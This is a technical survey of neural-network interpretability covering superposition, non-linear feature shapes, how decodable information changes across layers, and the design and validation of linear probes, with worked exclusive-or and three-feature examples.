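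Lee and colleagues therefore propose that any such claim should name the model, the place in it, the feature, the set of inputs and the acceptable error. It should also say whether the network uses the feature or whether the feature is merely decodable. These details make the hypothesis testable, but they also split it into a very large number of small hypotheses, so a researcher with a new feature has to start again.

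Attempts to control models suggest that how well a single direction represents a feature varies from feature to feature. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to bring out some behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined steering on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the differences between activations for opposite answers all pointed roughly the same way. Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight line is a poor approximation of the behaviour. The evidence is a correlation, so it remains an inference that those behaviours have a curved form.

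### More features than dimensions

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. If it stores a third feature, the directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

Suppose three features have directions of length 1 that lie at 120 degrees to one another in the plane: f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and f3 = (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activation is the sum of the active features' directions. We read a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. Each direction gives 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

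| Active features | Activation | Readouts for f1, f2, f3 | After clipping negatives to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f1 and f2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| f1, f2 and f3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, clipping recovers its value exactly. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so an analyst can still identify them but will underestimate their strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the layer looks the same as when none are active, so no decoding method can distinguish those two cases.

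The scheme works well only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If three features are each active independently on 10% of inputs, two or more are active together on 2.8% of inputs, but this rises to 50% if each is active half the time.

Training can lead a small model to store more features than it has units. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained a simplified version of a model by Elhage's group to compress 100 features into 20 units and rebuild them with a clipped readout. When the features were sparse, the model stored more than 20 of them, and the sparser they were, the more it stored.

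How far can this go? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that the answer depends on how one reads the features out. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of units. An older result says that d need only grow like k log(m/k) if any method of decoding is allowed. Garg and colleagues prove that if each readout must be a plain weighted sum, about k² log m units are enough, and that almost as many are necessary, on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). (All three expressions leave out constant factors.)

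The square can be derived with a rough argument. When k features are active, a readout picks up a little interference from each. To keep the total below an error ε, each overlap must stay below about ε/k. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be at least about k²/ε². The factor log m accounts for the pairs that overlap most when there are many features.

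In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units, which is consistent with the idea that layers store far more features than they have dimensions. The cases differ in how many features can be active together. With a million features, going from 10 active at once to 20 multiplies the older expression by about 1.9, but the two linear ones by 2.9 and 4. These guarantees cover every possible combination of active features, so a network that handles only typical combinations may need fewer units.

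Clipping fixed the three-feature example when one feature was active, but Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to each readout makes little difference in general. The large saving requires a more powerful decoder, such as one that searches for the features of least total strength that could have produced the activation. A unit in the next layer cannot run that search in one step, so an analyst with such a decoder may recover features that the next layer cannot use directly.

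Garg and colleagues also show that a feature may need two directions, one for storing it and another for reading it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along (1, 0) picks up 0.6 from "happy". Reading it along (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 from "cat" and 0 from "happy". So (1, −0.75) is the better direction for detecting "cat", while (1, 0) is the one to use for adding it.

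Superposition may also explain the invisible patterns. If a feature overlaps slightly with hundreds of others, an adversary can activate each of those by a tiny amount, and the small contributions add up to a large false activation of the feature. The change to the image would look like noise, because the features it activates have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from relabelled images because the alterations contain mixtures of ordinary, useful features.

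Their experiments give this some support. The small model was generally more vulnerable to attack when it had more superposition, and training it against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly: a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few learned directions at a time, did better on networks trained to resist attack. If Gorton and Lewis are right, the network's features may be nameable even where the pattern in the pixels is not, and the challenge from Ilyas and colleagues would be much weaker. But nobody has yet changed the amount of superposition in a full-sized network to see whether its vulnerability changes.

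### Circles, shells and frequent pairs

Some features do not fit on a line. Lee and colleagues collect several cases. In the best known, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles.

A circle suits a feature that repeats, such as the day of the week. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, "three days later" is the same rotation from any starting day. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, those two adjacent days would be at opposite ends. No single direction captures the whole circular arrangement. For example, the value along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday but 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

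This counts against the strong hypothesis if a feature must have exactly one direction, but it counts less strongly against a looser version. The circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to recover a day's position on it, and Gorton and Lewis mention that the hypothesis can be extended to features with more than one dimension. A straight cut also separates any one day from the other six, so an analyst who tested only for "is it Monday?" would find a good linear feature and might never notice the circle.

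Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that some recurrent networks store a token's position in a sequence in concentric layers, like those of an onion. Distance from the centre gives the position, whatever the direction. If each layer goes all the way round, no straight cut can separate an inner layer from an outer one, just as no straight line can separate the inputs that make exclusive-or true from those that make it false. Lee and colleagues also list spirals, including one for numbers used in addition.

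We therefore need to know when linear structure appears. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single linear map could take the model's activation for the first member of a pair, such as a country, to its activation for the second, such as its capital, for every pair in a relation. According to Lee and colleagues, such maps tended to work when the two members had often occurred together in the training text, and to fail when they had not. Countries and their capitals often occur together, while companies and their chief executives do so less often.

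Earlier work found that models learn both relations well, so a model can have the information without representing it linearly. An analyst who finds no linear map has therefore learned little about whether the model can name a company's chief executive. The linear form seems to reflect how often writers mention two things together at least as much as how simple the relation is. Lee and colleagues add that frequency may not be the only factor and that nobody has established whether it is a cause.

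### One picture from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) question whether ordinary training produces whole features at all, a more basic issue than what shape each feature takes. They call their proposal the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms where one would do. It is entangled if things that ought to be independent affect each other, as when changing someone's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves behind them.

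The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single image. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting each hidden unit's output at every pixel shows how that unit behaves on every possible input, so an analyst can see everything the network does.

One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from a screen of 15, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull, starting from random weights and using ordinary gradient methods. The two pictures look identical.

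The hidden units of the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the picture match only at the output. Changing one weight at a time confirms the difference. Changing some single weights in the evolved network opens the mouth or makes the skull wink, whereas changing a weight in the trained network distorts the picture in no meaningful way.

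This is compatible with simplicity bias, even though the trained network found the messier solution. Simplicity bias, as Shah and colleagues measure it, concerns the function from input to output, and here both solutions compute the same function. A preference for simple functions doesn't favor one way of computing a function over another, so even a very strong simplicity bias would not guarantee simple hidden features.

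One objection is that Kumar and colleagues looked at single units, and tidy features might lie along other directions, as a and b did in the layer that stored a + b and a − b. They think this unlikely because the units contain so much fine detail unrelated to the skull. They also re-plotted the activations along their main directions of variation and changed the weights in random directions, and neither test depends on a choice of units. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but some curved arrangement could still make sense of the patchwork.

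How far the result generalizes is less certain. The evolved network grew from smaller ones over many generations, and people had to like the picture at every stage. The trained network only had to copy one picture, and a symmetrical internal structure would not have improved its training score. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient training must always have this effect, and they offer the skull as an analogy for large models.

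Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence for language models. They report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten instead of nine each time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. The model may have separate mechanisms for adding different things, or a single mechanism that the animal words disrupted. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such signs of fracture may disappear in larger models, but argue that the fracture itself could remain.

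*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) accepts the hypothesis and restates it in causal terms, as the claim that two representations can agree on every observation and still disagree after an intervention. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) reports contrary evidence from recurrent networks that track two hidden quantities as observations accumulate. A network's representations of the two became entangled by the final observation when training adjusted only the connections into and out of the network, but stayed separate when training adjusted the whole network. Full training can therefore keep features apart on at least some tasks. It may matter that the two quantities could vary, whereas the skull never had to change.

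## Why the knowledge belongs to a particular layer

Each hidden layer has its own latent space, and a feature with a simple form in one layer may have a complicated form in the next, or may be gone. An analyst who wants to read knowledge out of a network therefore has to choose a layer. The choice depends on how much information about the input the layer's activation still holds and how easily a simple method, such as a linear probe, can extract it, both of which change with depth.

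### Layers can keep information or lose it

In a plain feed-forward network, each layer computes its activation from the previous layer's activation and nothing else. If two inputs produce the same activation at one layer, they also produce the same activation at every later layer, so no later computation can tell them apart. The general version is a theorem called the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

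I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Let X be any property of the input, Y the activation h(l) and Z the next activation h(l+1). The theorem then means that h(l+1) cannot hold more information about that property than h(l) did.

Suppose a decoder recovers some property from h(l+1). Anyone who has h(l) can use the network's weights to compute h(l+1) and then apply the same decoder. So the best possible decoder never does worse at an earlier layer, and by this standard no layer is a better place to look than the raw input.

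*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports that linear classifiers predict an image's label much better from a network's late layers than from its early ones, although the late layers can't hold more information about the label. It compares a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in the image file. The printout has at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognise the lion quickly enough to escape.

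The conflict is only apparent, because the argument assumes a decoder that can carry out the network's next step before reading anything. A linear probe can't do that, because the next step is usually non-linear. Its accuracy can therefore rise from one layer to the next while the information stays the same or falls.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a definition. Let V be the set of functions a reader may use, each of which turns X into probabilities for the possible values of Y. For each function, take the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true value, and let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average that any function in V achieves. Let H_V(Y | ∅) be the lowest average without access to X. The usable information is the difference:

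I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, which cannot rise from layer to layer, though it can rise when V is smaller. In one of the paper's examples, an encrypted message holds as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing time could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

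Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies this, because features only make existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information and does not cover usable information, which is a different quantity.

### The exclusive-or network, layer by layer

We can calculate this exactly for the exclusive-or network with hidden units for OR and AND. Assuming the four inputs are equally common, the table gives the best accuracy that any linear probe can reach at each layer, and the best that any decoder can reach.

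| Property and reader | Input (x1, x2) | Hidden layer (h1, h2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, linear probe | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Exclusive-or, any decoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| x1, linear probe | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| x1, any decoder | 100% | 75% | 50% |

No straight line through the inputs gets all four cases of exclusive-or right. The test "x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5", for example, fails only on (1,1). In the hidden layer, the network's own test, "h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5", gets all four right, and the output is the answer itself.

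Decoding accuracy for x1 falls from layer to layer. At the input, a probe can read x1 directly. In the hidden layer, (0,1) and (1,0) have the same activation but different values of x1, so any decoder must give them the same answer and be wrong about one. It can still get (0,0) and (1,1) right, for a total of three out of four. At the output, the network gives 1 for both (0,1) and (1,0), and 0 for both (0,0) and (1,1). Each output is equally likely to come from either value of x1, so a decoder can only guess.

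The linear probe scores 75% in two cases, for different reasons. At the input, it cannot fully decode exclusive-or, though a four-row lookup table can. In the hidden layer, half the information about x1 is gone, and no decoder can score above 75%. An analyst with only the linear probe's score could not tell these cases apart.

Accuracy also overstates how useful the input is. Suppose a linear reader gives probabilities, with log-odds equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Its log-odds for (0,0) and (1,1), where exclusive-or is false, add up to the same total as its log-odds for (0,1) and (1,0), where it is true. Raising the total for the true cases therefore raises it equally for the false ones, and the reader can do no better than give every case a probability of 1/2. By Xu and colleagues' measure, the usable information about exclusive-or is 0 bits at the input and 1 bit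 in the hidden layer, although the mutual information is 1 bit at both.

A simple probe can recover a feature only after the network has computed it and before the network discards it. Exclusive-or becomes readable in the hidden layer, where x1 is already harder to recover, so no single layer is best for recovering both.

### What transformers change

A transformer's layers do not replace one activation with another. At each position in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each attention layer and each MLP computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. Leaving out details, a block does this:

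h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Earlier results therefore stay in the stream unless something removes them. If we rebuilt the exclusive-or network this way, the stream would hold five numbers, starting as (x1, x2, 0, 0, 0). The hidden step would fill in h1 and h2, and the output step would fill in the answer. A linear probe could then read x1 with 100% accuracy at every layer, including the last, but this would show only that nothing had erased x1.

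Real streams have less room. A later block can cancel an earlier result by adding its negative, or make it harder to read by adding other features along overlapping directions. The data processing inequality still holds for the whole stream, because each of its states depends only on the one before.

Information present in a later layer can be missing from an earlier one if the signal can bypass the earlier layer. Alain and Bengio demonstrated this with a deliberately unreasonable 128-layer network for recognising handwritten digits. They made it trainable by adding a connection that carried the input past the first half. The later layers worked because they received the input through this connection, but probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers. An analyst who probes the output of a single attention layer or MLP, instead of the residual stream, may likewise miss information that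 is present further on.

Attention also moves information between positions. A word's embedding contains no information about the words around it, but after a few blocks the activations at its position may contain a good deal. The inequality applies to all positions together, so information can still accumulate at one of them.

Another change concerns coordinates. In a plain network, the seventh unit of one layer has no special connection with the seventh unit of the next. In a residual stream, the numbers line up, because each block adds to them. If a probe reads along a direction w, its reading at the next layer is

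w·h(l+1) = w·h(l) + w·F(h(l)).

A probe fitted at layer l will still work at layer l+1 if the block between them adds little along the probe's direction w. If the block adds a lot, the probe may fail even though the feature is still readable along another direction. These changes accumulate, so neighbouring layers partly share a coordinate system, but distant layers may share much less of it.

It is harder to compare layers when their coordinates differ. Lee and colleagues describe maps that Jack Merullo and colleagues fitted from a country's activation in an earlier layer to its capital's activation in the last. Such a map has to cover both the relation between the country and its capital and any change of coordinates between the two layers.

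### Early measurements

Alain and Bengio measured how well a photograph's category can be read at different depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They fitted a separate linear probe at each of 17 places to predict the category. The probes' error was 99% at the input, 88% after the third block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth. Error rose only once from one probe to the next, by one percentage point.

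Part of this trend may come from the measuring method. Averaging each of the network's channels over the whole image kept the probes small and gave them 256 numbers to work with in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks with 1,024 channels each, so the number of channels can't explain the whole trend.

A feature can become easier to read in later layers without any learning. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while the weights were still random. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. So an analyst who finds that a feature is easier to read in layer 3 than at the input should check an untrained network before crediting the difference to training.

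In both cases, the probe and the network were trained on the same task. Training directly pushes the last layer to make the categories linearly separable, because a linear classifier comes next. Alain and Bengio point out that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Their results do not show where a network would hold features it was not trained to report.

Researchers can test this in language models. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied BERT, a 2018 transformer trained to fill in missing words and judge whether one sentence followed another. They probed it for eight kinds of linguistic label that were not part of its training. Each probe received activations for only the words it had to label, so any information it used from the rest of the sentence must have reached those positions inside BERT.

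Two methods located each kind of label in the network's layers. In the first, the probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights, so a large weight marked a layer that helped. The second used a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured how much each new layer improved the score. Both methods gave the same general order. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

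The methods gave different layers. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest improvements for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the largest weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that shallow statistics are enough to guess many easy cases in early layers, while hard cases need more layers. If so, which layer holds semantic roles depends on whether "holds" means that most examples become readable at that layer or that the layer helps a probe most overall. For some semantic tasks, the weights were close to uniform, so no small group of layers stood out.

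Even the order holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "toronto" as a place, then reclassified it as an organisation (the sports team) after identifying it as the thing being smoked. The word's role in the sentence, which is supposed to be resolved later than its entity type, seems to have helped settle that type.

### Where newer models are easiest to read

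More recent work often finds the most useful activations in the middle of a language model. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested each layer of several models on 32 text tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

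This comparison somewhat favours the middle layers because it picks the best of many layers after seeing the scores and compares it with one fixed layer. That would produce a small advantage even if all the layers were equally good. A fairer test chooses one depth and uses it for every model. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) report such figures for nine language models on 24 classification tasks in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. Reading the residual stream at 60% of the model's depth instead of at the end changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, with an average gain of about half a point. The test still wasn't blind, since they chose 60% after seeing where these models did best. The tasks and models differ from those in *Layer by Layer*, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make the advantage of the middle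 layers look less dependable.

Odonnat and colleagues found a larger effect when they also varied the place within the block. They fitted more than 144,000 linear probes to language and vision models, at up to eight places in each block. In language models, the most useful place was usually just before the MLP, at the normalisation step that rescales the numbers at each position. Reading there at 60% depth gained between 2.0 and 3.5 points over the end of the stream in all nine models. Everything at that step comes from the stream leaving the previous block, so it cannot hold more information than that stream. It must instead be easier for a linear probe to read.

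In vision models, the best place was most often the inner activation of the MLP, usually in the final block. It typically has more units than the stream, which may give its probes an advantage. Choosing only the best layer of the stream captured 39% of the gain from choosing the best layer and place together in language models, and 32% in vision models.

Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer does worse because it becomes too specialised for the training task, while the middle layers balance useful detail against noise. They support this with a measure of compression, the entropy of all the activations for one prompt. This entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along their i-th main direction. It is low when a few directions dominate. In autoregressive models, which predict each word or word piece from the ones before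 it, the entropy drops in the middle layers.

Entropy here measures how evenly the activations spread over their directions, which may affect how easy they are to read. A drop in entropy does not show that information was lost. Suppose the activations vary equally along two directions, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Multiplying one coordinate by ten lowers the entropy to about 0.08 bits, but dividing by ten reverses the change. Skean and colleagues also describe the activations as expanding again after the middle layers, which the data processing inequality would forbid if entropy measured information about the input.

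They attribute the advantage of intermediate layers to autoregressive training. On ImageNet, the results of four vision models trained without it improved steadily towards the last layer, while those of an autoregressive vision model peaked in the middle. However, they report the same advantage in BERT, which is not autoregressive. Odonnat and colleagues also found that middle layers beat the last layer in some vision models without autoregressive training, particularly on images unlike those in the training data.

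A better explanation may be how much the probe's task differs from what the network learned to do. When Odonnat and colleagues trained a pretrained vision model further on the probe's own task, the curve of probe accuracy across layers straightened and rose towards the last layer, much as in Alain and Bengio's classifiers. They also fitted probes on clean images and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones. As the corruption got worse, the best-performing probes were at earlier layers. This explanation also fits the language results, since classifying a whole text is a different task from predicting the next word.

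Some features do not peak in the middle layers and then fade. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to predict how many more tokens (words or word pieces) a language model would write before stopping. A probe using activations from all layers of a Llama model solving school maths problems was off by about 37 tokens on average, compared with about 70 for always guessing the median.

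They fitted a separate probe at each layer of another model, Qwen3-4B, to see where this information lies. The error was high in the early layers, fell through the middle third and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the upper third. A probe with access to all the layers did better than any single-layer probe, either because different layers hold different parts of the information or because it had many more parameters to fit. An earlier study with a non-linear probe found the most informative layers between the 8th and the 15th. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that such localisation is "dependent on the setup".

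### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

There is a good theoretical reason to expect linear features in a language model's last layer. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final activation h(L) by that word's list of output weights, written u, coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. It then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. When we compare two words, the total cancels:

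log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h(L)·(u_queen − u_king)

Subtracting the model's list of output weights for "king" from its list for "queen" gives a direction, and the dot product of the final activation with that direction is exactly how much higher the model scores "queen" than "king". Kiho Park and colleagues used this in 2024 to explain how concepts such as gender could correspond to directions. Yibo Jiang and colleagues argued that year that the usual training objective encourages this structure.

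As Lee and colleagues point out, these results cover only the last layer. An earlier layer's activation passes through further blocks with non-linear steps before the output, so the log-odds are no longer a weighted sum of that activation, and the derivation fails. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. Linear readings of sentiment are strongest there and then decline, while those of time and place stop improving about halfway through the network. A study of six behaviours, including flattery and refusal, found linear methods most effective at the 15th of 28 layers. The near-perfect reading of "my piece" and "your piece" in the Othello network came from the fourth of seven layers. The non-linear shapes collected by Lee and colleagues came most often from the last layer, where the theory gives the least reason to expect them.

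Some of the mismatch may come from comparing different features. The theory guarantees a direction for a contrast between possible next words. Most of the experiments test for features of the text so far, such as whether a review is positive or where a city lies. A model doesn't have to keep those features readable once it has used them to choose a word, just as the exclusive-or network's output gives the answer perfectly but reveals nothing about x1. This could explain why linear readings decline towards the last layers, but not why the middle layers should be linear.

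The argument that directions are easy for the next layer to use applies to early layers as well as middle ones, so it does not predict a peak halfway through the network. Skean and colleagues' account of compression concerns how useful the middle layers are, and a useful representation need not be linear. Lee and colleagues list the question as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a proof about the last layer gives little support to a linear method applied to layer 15.

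### What a claim has to name

These difficulties are a reason to state such claims as Lee and colleagues propose, with the model, location, feature, data and acceptable error all named. In their formal version, a feature f has a linear representation at location l of a given model, for data D, if some weights W and constant b keep the average error within a tolerance ε:

average over D of error(W·h(l)(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

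If we count a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, the average error is one minus the accuracy. For exclusive-or in the small network, this error is 0.25 at the input and 0 in the hidden layer. With a tolerance of 0.1, the claim is false at the input and true in the hidden layer.

The data can also change which layer the knowledge seems to belong to, even when the network stays the same. If the input (1,1) never occurs, exclusive-or agrees with OR on the other three inputs, so a linear probe can read it from the input without error. An analyst who tested only those three would report that exclusive-or needs no hidden layer.

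In a transformer, "layer 15" doesn't fully specify where an activation comes from. We also need to know whether it was taken from the residual stream or from a step within the block, and whether it belongs to one token or is an average over many. The exact version of the model matters too, because further training can change which layer is best.

To show that the network uses a feature, researchers need to intervene on the feature as well as read it. The layer where a feature is easiest to read may not be the one where changing it has the most effect.

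Merzouk and colleagues found that a linear probe can read the number of remaining tokens from the residual stream in the upper third of Qwen3-4B's layers, with an average error of about 80 tokens. This result is for answers to school maths problems that the model finished within the length limit, and they note that it does not show which layers would matter in a larger model.

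## Reading features out of activations

Analysts usually read features from a chosen layer in four steps. They choose a set of inputs, run the network on them and record the layer's activations, fit a function that predicts a property of the input from its activation, and test that function on inputs they kept out of the fitting. The last step is essential because layers are large. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a weighted sum of them can normally reproduce any yes-or-no labels for 1,000 inputs, even labels from coin tosses. A sum fitted to coin-toss labels does no better than chance on new inputs.

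Methods differ in what the analyst has to supply. A probe needs inputs labelled for the feature, while concept induction needs a catalogue of possible names. A sparse autoencoder can work from activations alone, but someone has to interpret the features it finds.

### Probes and concept vectors

A linear probe gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as a language model does with its scores for words:

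p = softmax(A·h(l) + b)

Each row of A holds the weights for one label. The analyst chooses A and b to minimise the loss, the average of −log p for the correct labels, without changing the network's weights. With two labels, one score is enough. For exclusive-or in the small network's hidden layer, the score 10·(h1 − h2) − 5 is 5 when the inputs differ and −5 when they match. Converting this score to a probability gives the correct label 99.3% on every input, so the loss is about 0.007.

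Probes can be scored by their accuracy on held-out inputs, but accuracy misleads when a feature is rare. If 95% of inputs lack the feature, a probe that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate. Many researchers therefore report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random input with the feature above a random input without it, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018. To get a vector for "striped", the analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, records a layer's activations for both, and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. The next step is to ask whether the direction matters for a class such as "zebra". For each zebra picture, the analyst calculates the slope of the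 network's zebra score along v:

slope = v · ∇score(h(l))

A positive slope means that a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The final result is the share of zebra pictures with a positive slope. Kim's group repeated the procedure with different random pictures, because a direction fitted to meaningless examples can also give a high share by chance. Unlike a probe's accuracy, the slope connects the feature to the network's output. However, it describes only a tiny step, and a larger one may have a different effect.

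### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Barez and colleagues credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with finding many kinds of information in activations, but warn that researchers still have to consider what they may conclude from these findings. The main worry is that a probe may learn the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the simple example of a probe that labels "walk" as a verb, which may have learned only that this word usually has this label, without using anything the network computed about the word's role in the sentence.

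Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise labels. In their control task, they gave each word a random part of speech from the 45 in use, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. English grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

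They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predict real parts of speech about equally well, but the largest is almost as good at predicting random ones. It could therefore have memorised the real labels, though this doesn't prove that it did, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same type of large probe scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on a random version. Dropout, a popular way of restraining a probe by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

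Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which makes it easier to memorise labels.

If that is right, a control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that prompts a language model for the label. The method scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison. Because other results in the paper indicated the opposite, the paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels.

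*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to how control tasks assign labels. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for any new word, which is a poor model of reading parts of speech from context.

A control task is more informative when it imitates a shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label, which a probe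 could learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they were using information besides position.

### Counting bits and testing untrained networks

Another way to penalise memorising is to count its cost. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches. After each batch, both sides fit the same probe to everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch:

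total bits = Σ −log₂ p(label), with p from a probe fitted only to earlier batches

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and each takes 1 bit to encode before the probe has learned the feature and 0.1 bits afterwards. If the probe needs 100 examples to learn the feature, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 bits. If it needs 800 examples, because it must memorise many separate cases, the total is 820 bits. A probe fitted to all 1,000 labels might have the same accuracy in both cases. Marty and colleagues applied the same kind of accounting to the training of whole networks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* used a probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective, and claims that its method, unlike theirs, does not require careful tuning of the probe.

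Neither selectivity nor description length shows whether the network learned the feature in training. To check, analysts run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, as Alain and Bengio did with handwritten digits. Hewitt and Liang cite work from 2018 in which limiting the probe's training examples helped to distinguish trained networks from random ones. This makes sense if random layers preserve the identity of each word, because a probe with enough examples can then learn to predict the feature from the words themselves.

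### Naming single units with two million classes

A probe can find only a feature that somebody thought to label. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, started with a unit and searched for its name. Their network sorted photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and they studied the 64 units of a layer near the output. For each unit, they did the following:

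1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network. Those that activated the unit to at least 80% of its maximum became positive examples, and those that reached at most 20% became negative examples.
2. They linked each photograph to a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia, using existing lists of the objects in each picture. The network never saw these lists.
3. A program searched for a class, or a combination of classes, that fitted the positive examples and not the negative ones. This is concept induction. The program ranked candidates by coverage, the share of all the examples that a class puts on the correct side.
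4. They searched Google Images for the winning name and ran the new pictures through the network. The name passed if at least 80% of these pictures activated the unit strongly.

For one unit, the best candidate name was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. The unit activated for 165 of 186 new pictures of crosswalks (89%), compared with 29% of pictures found with other names.

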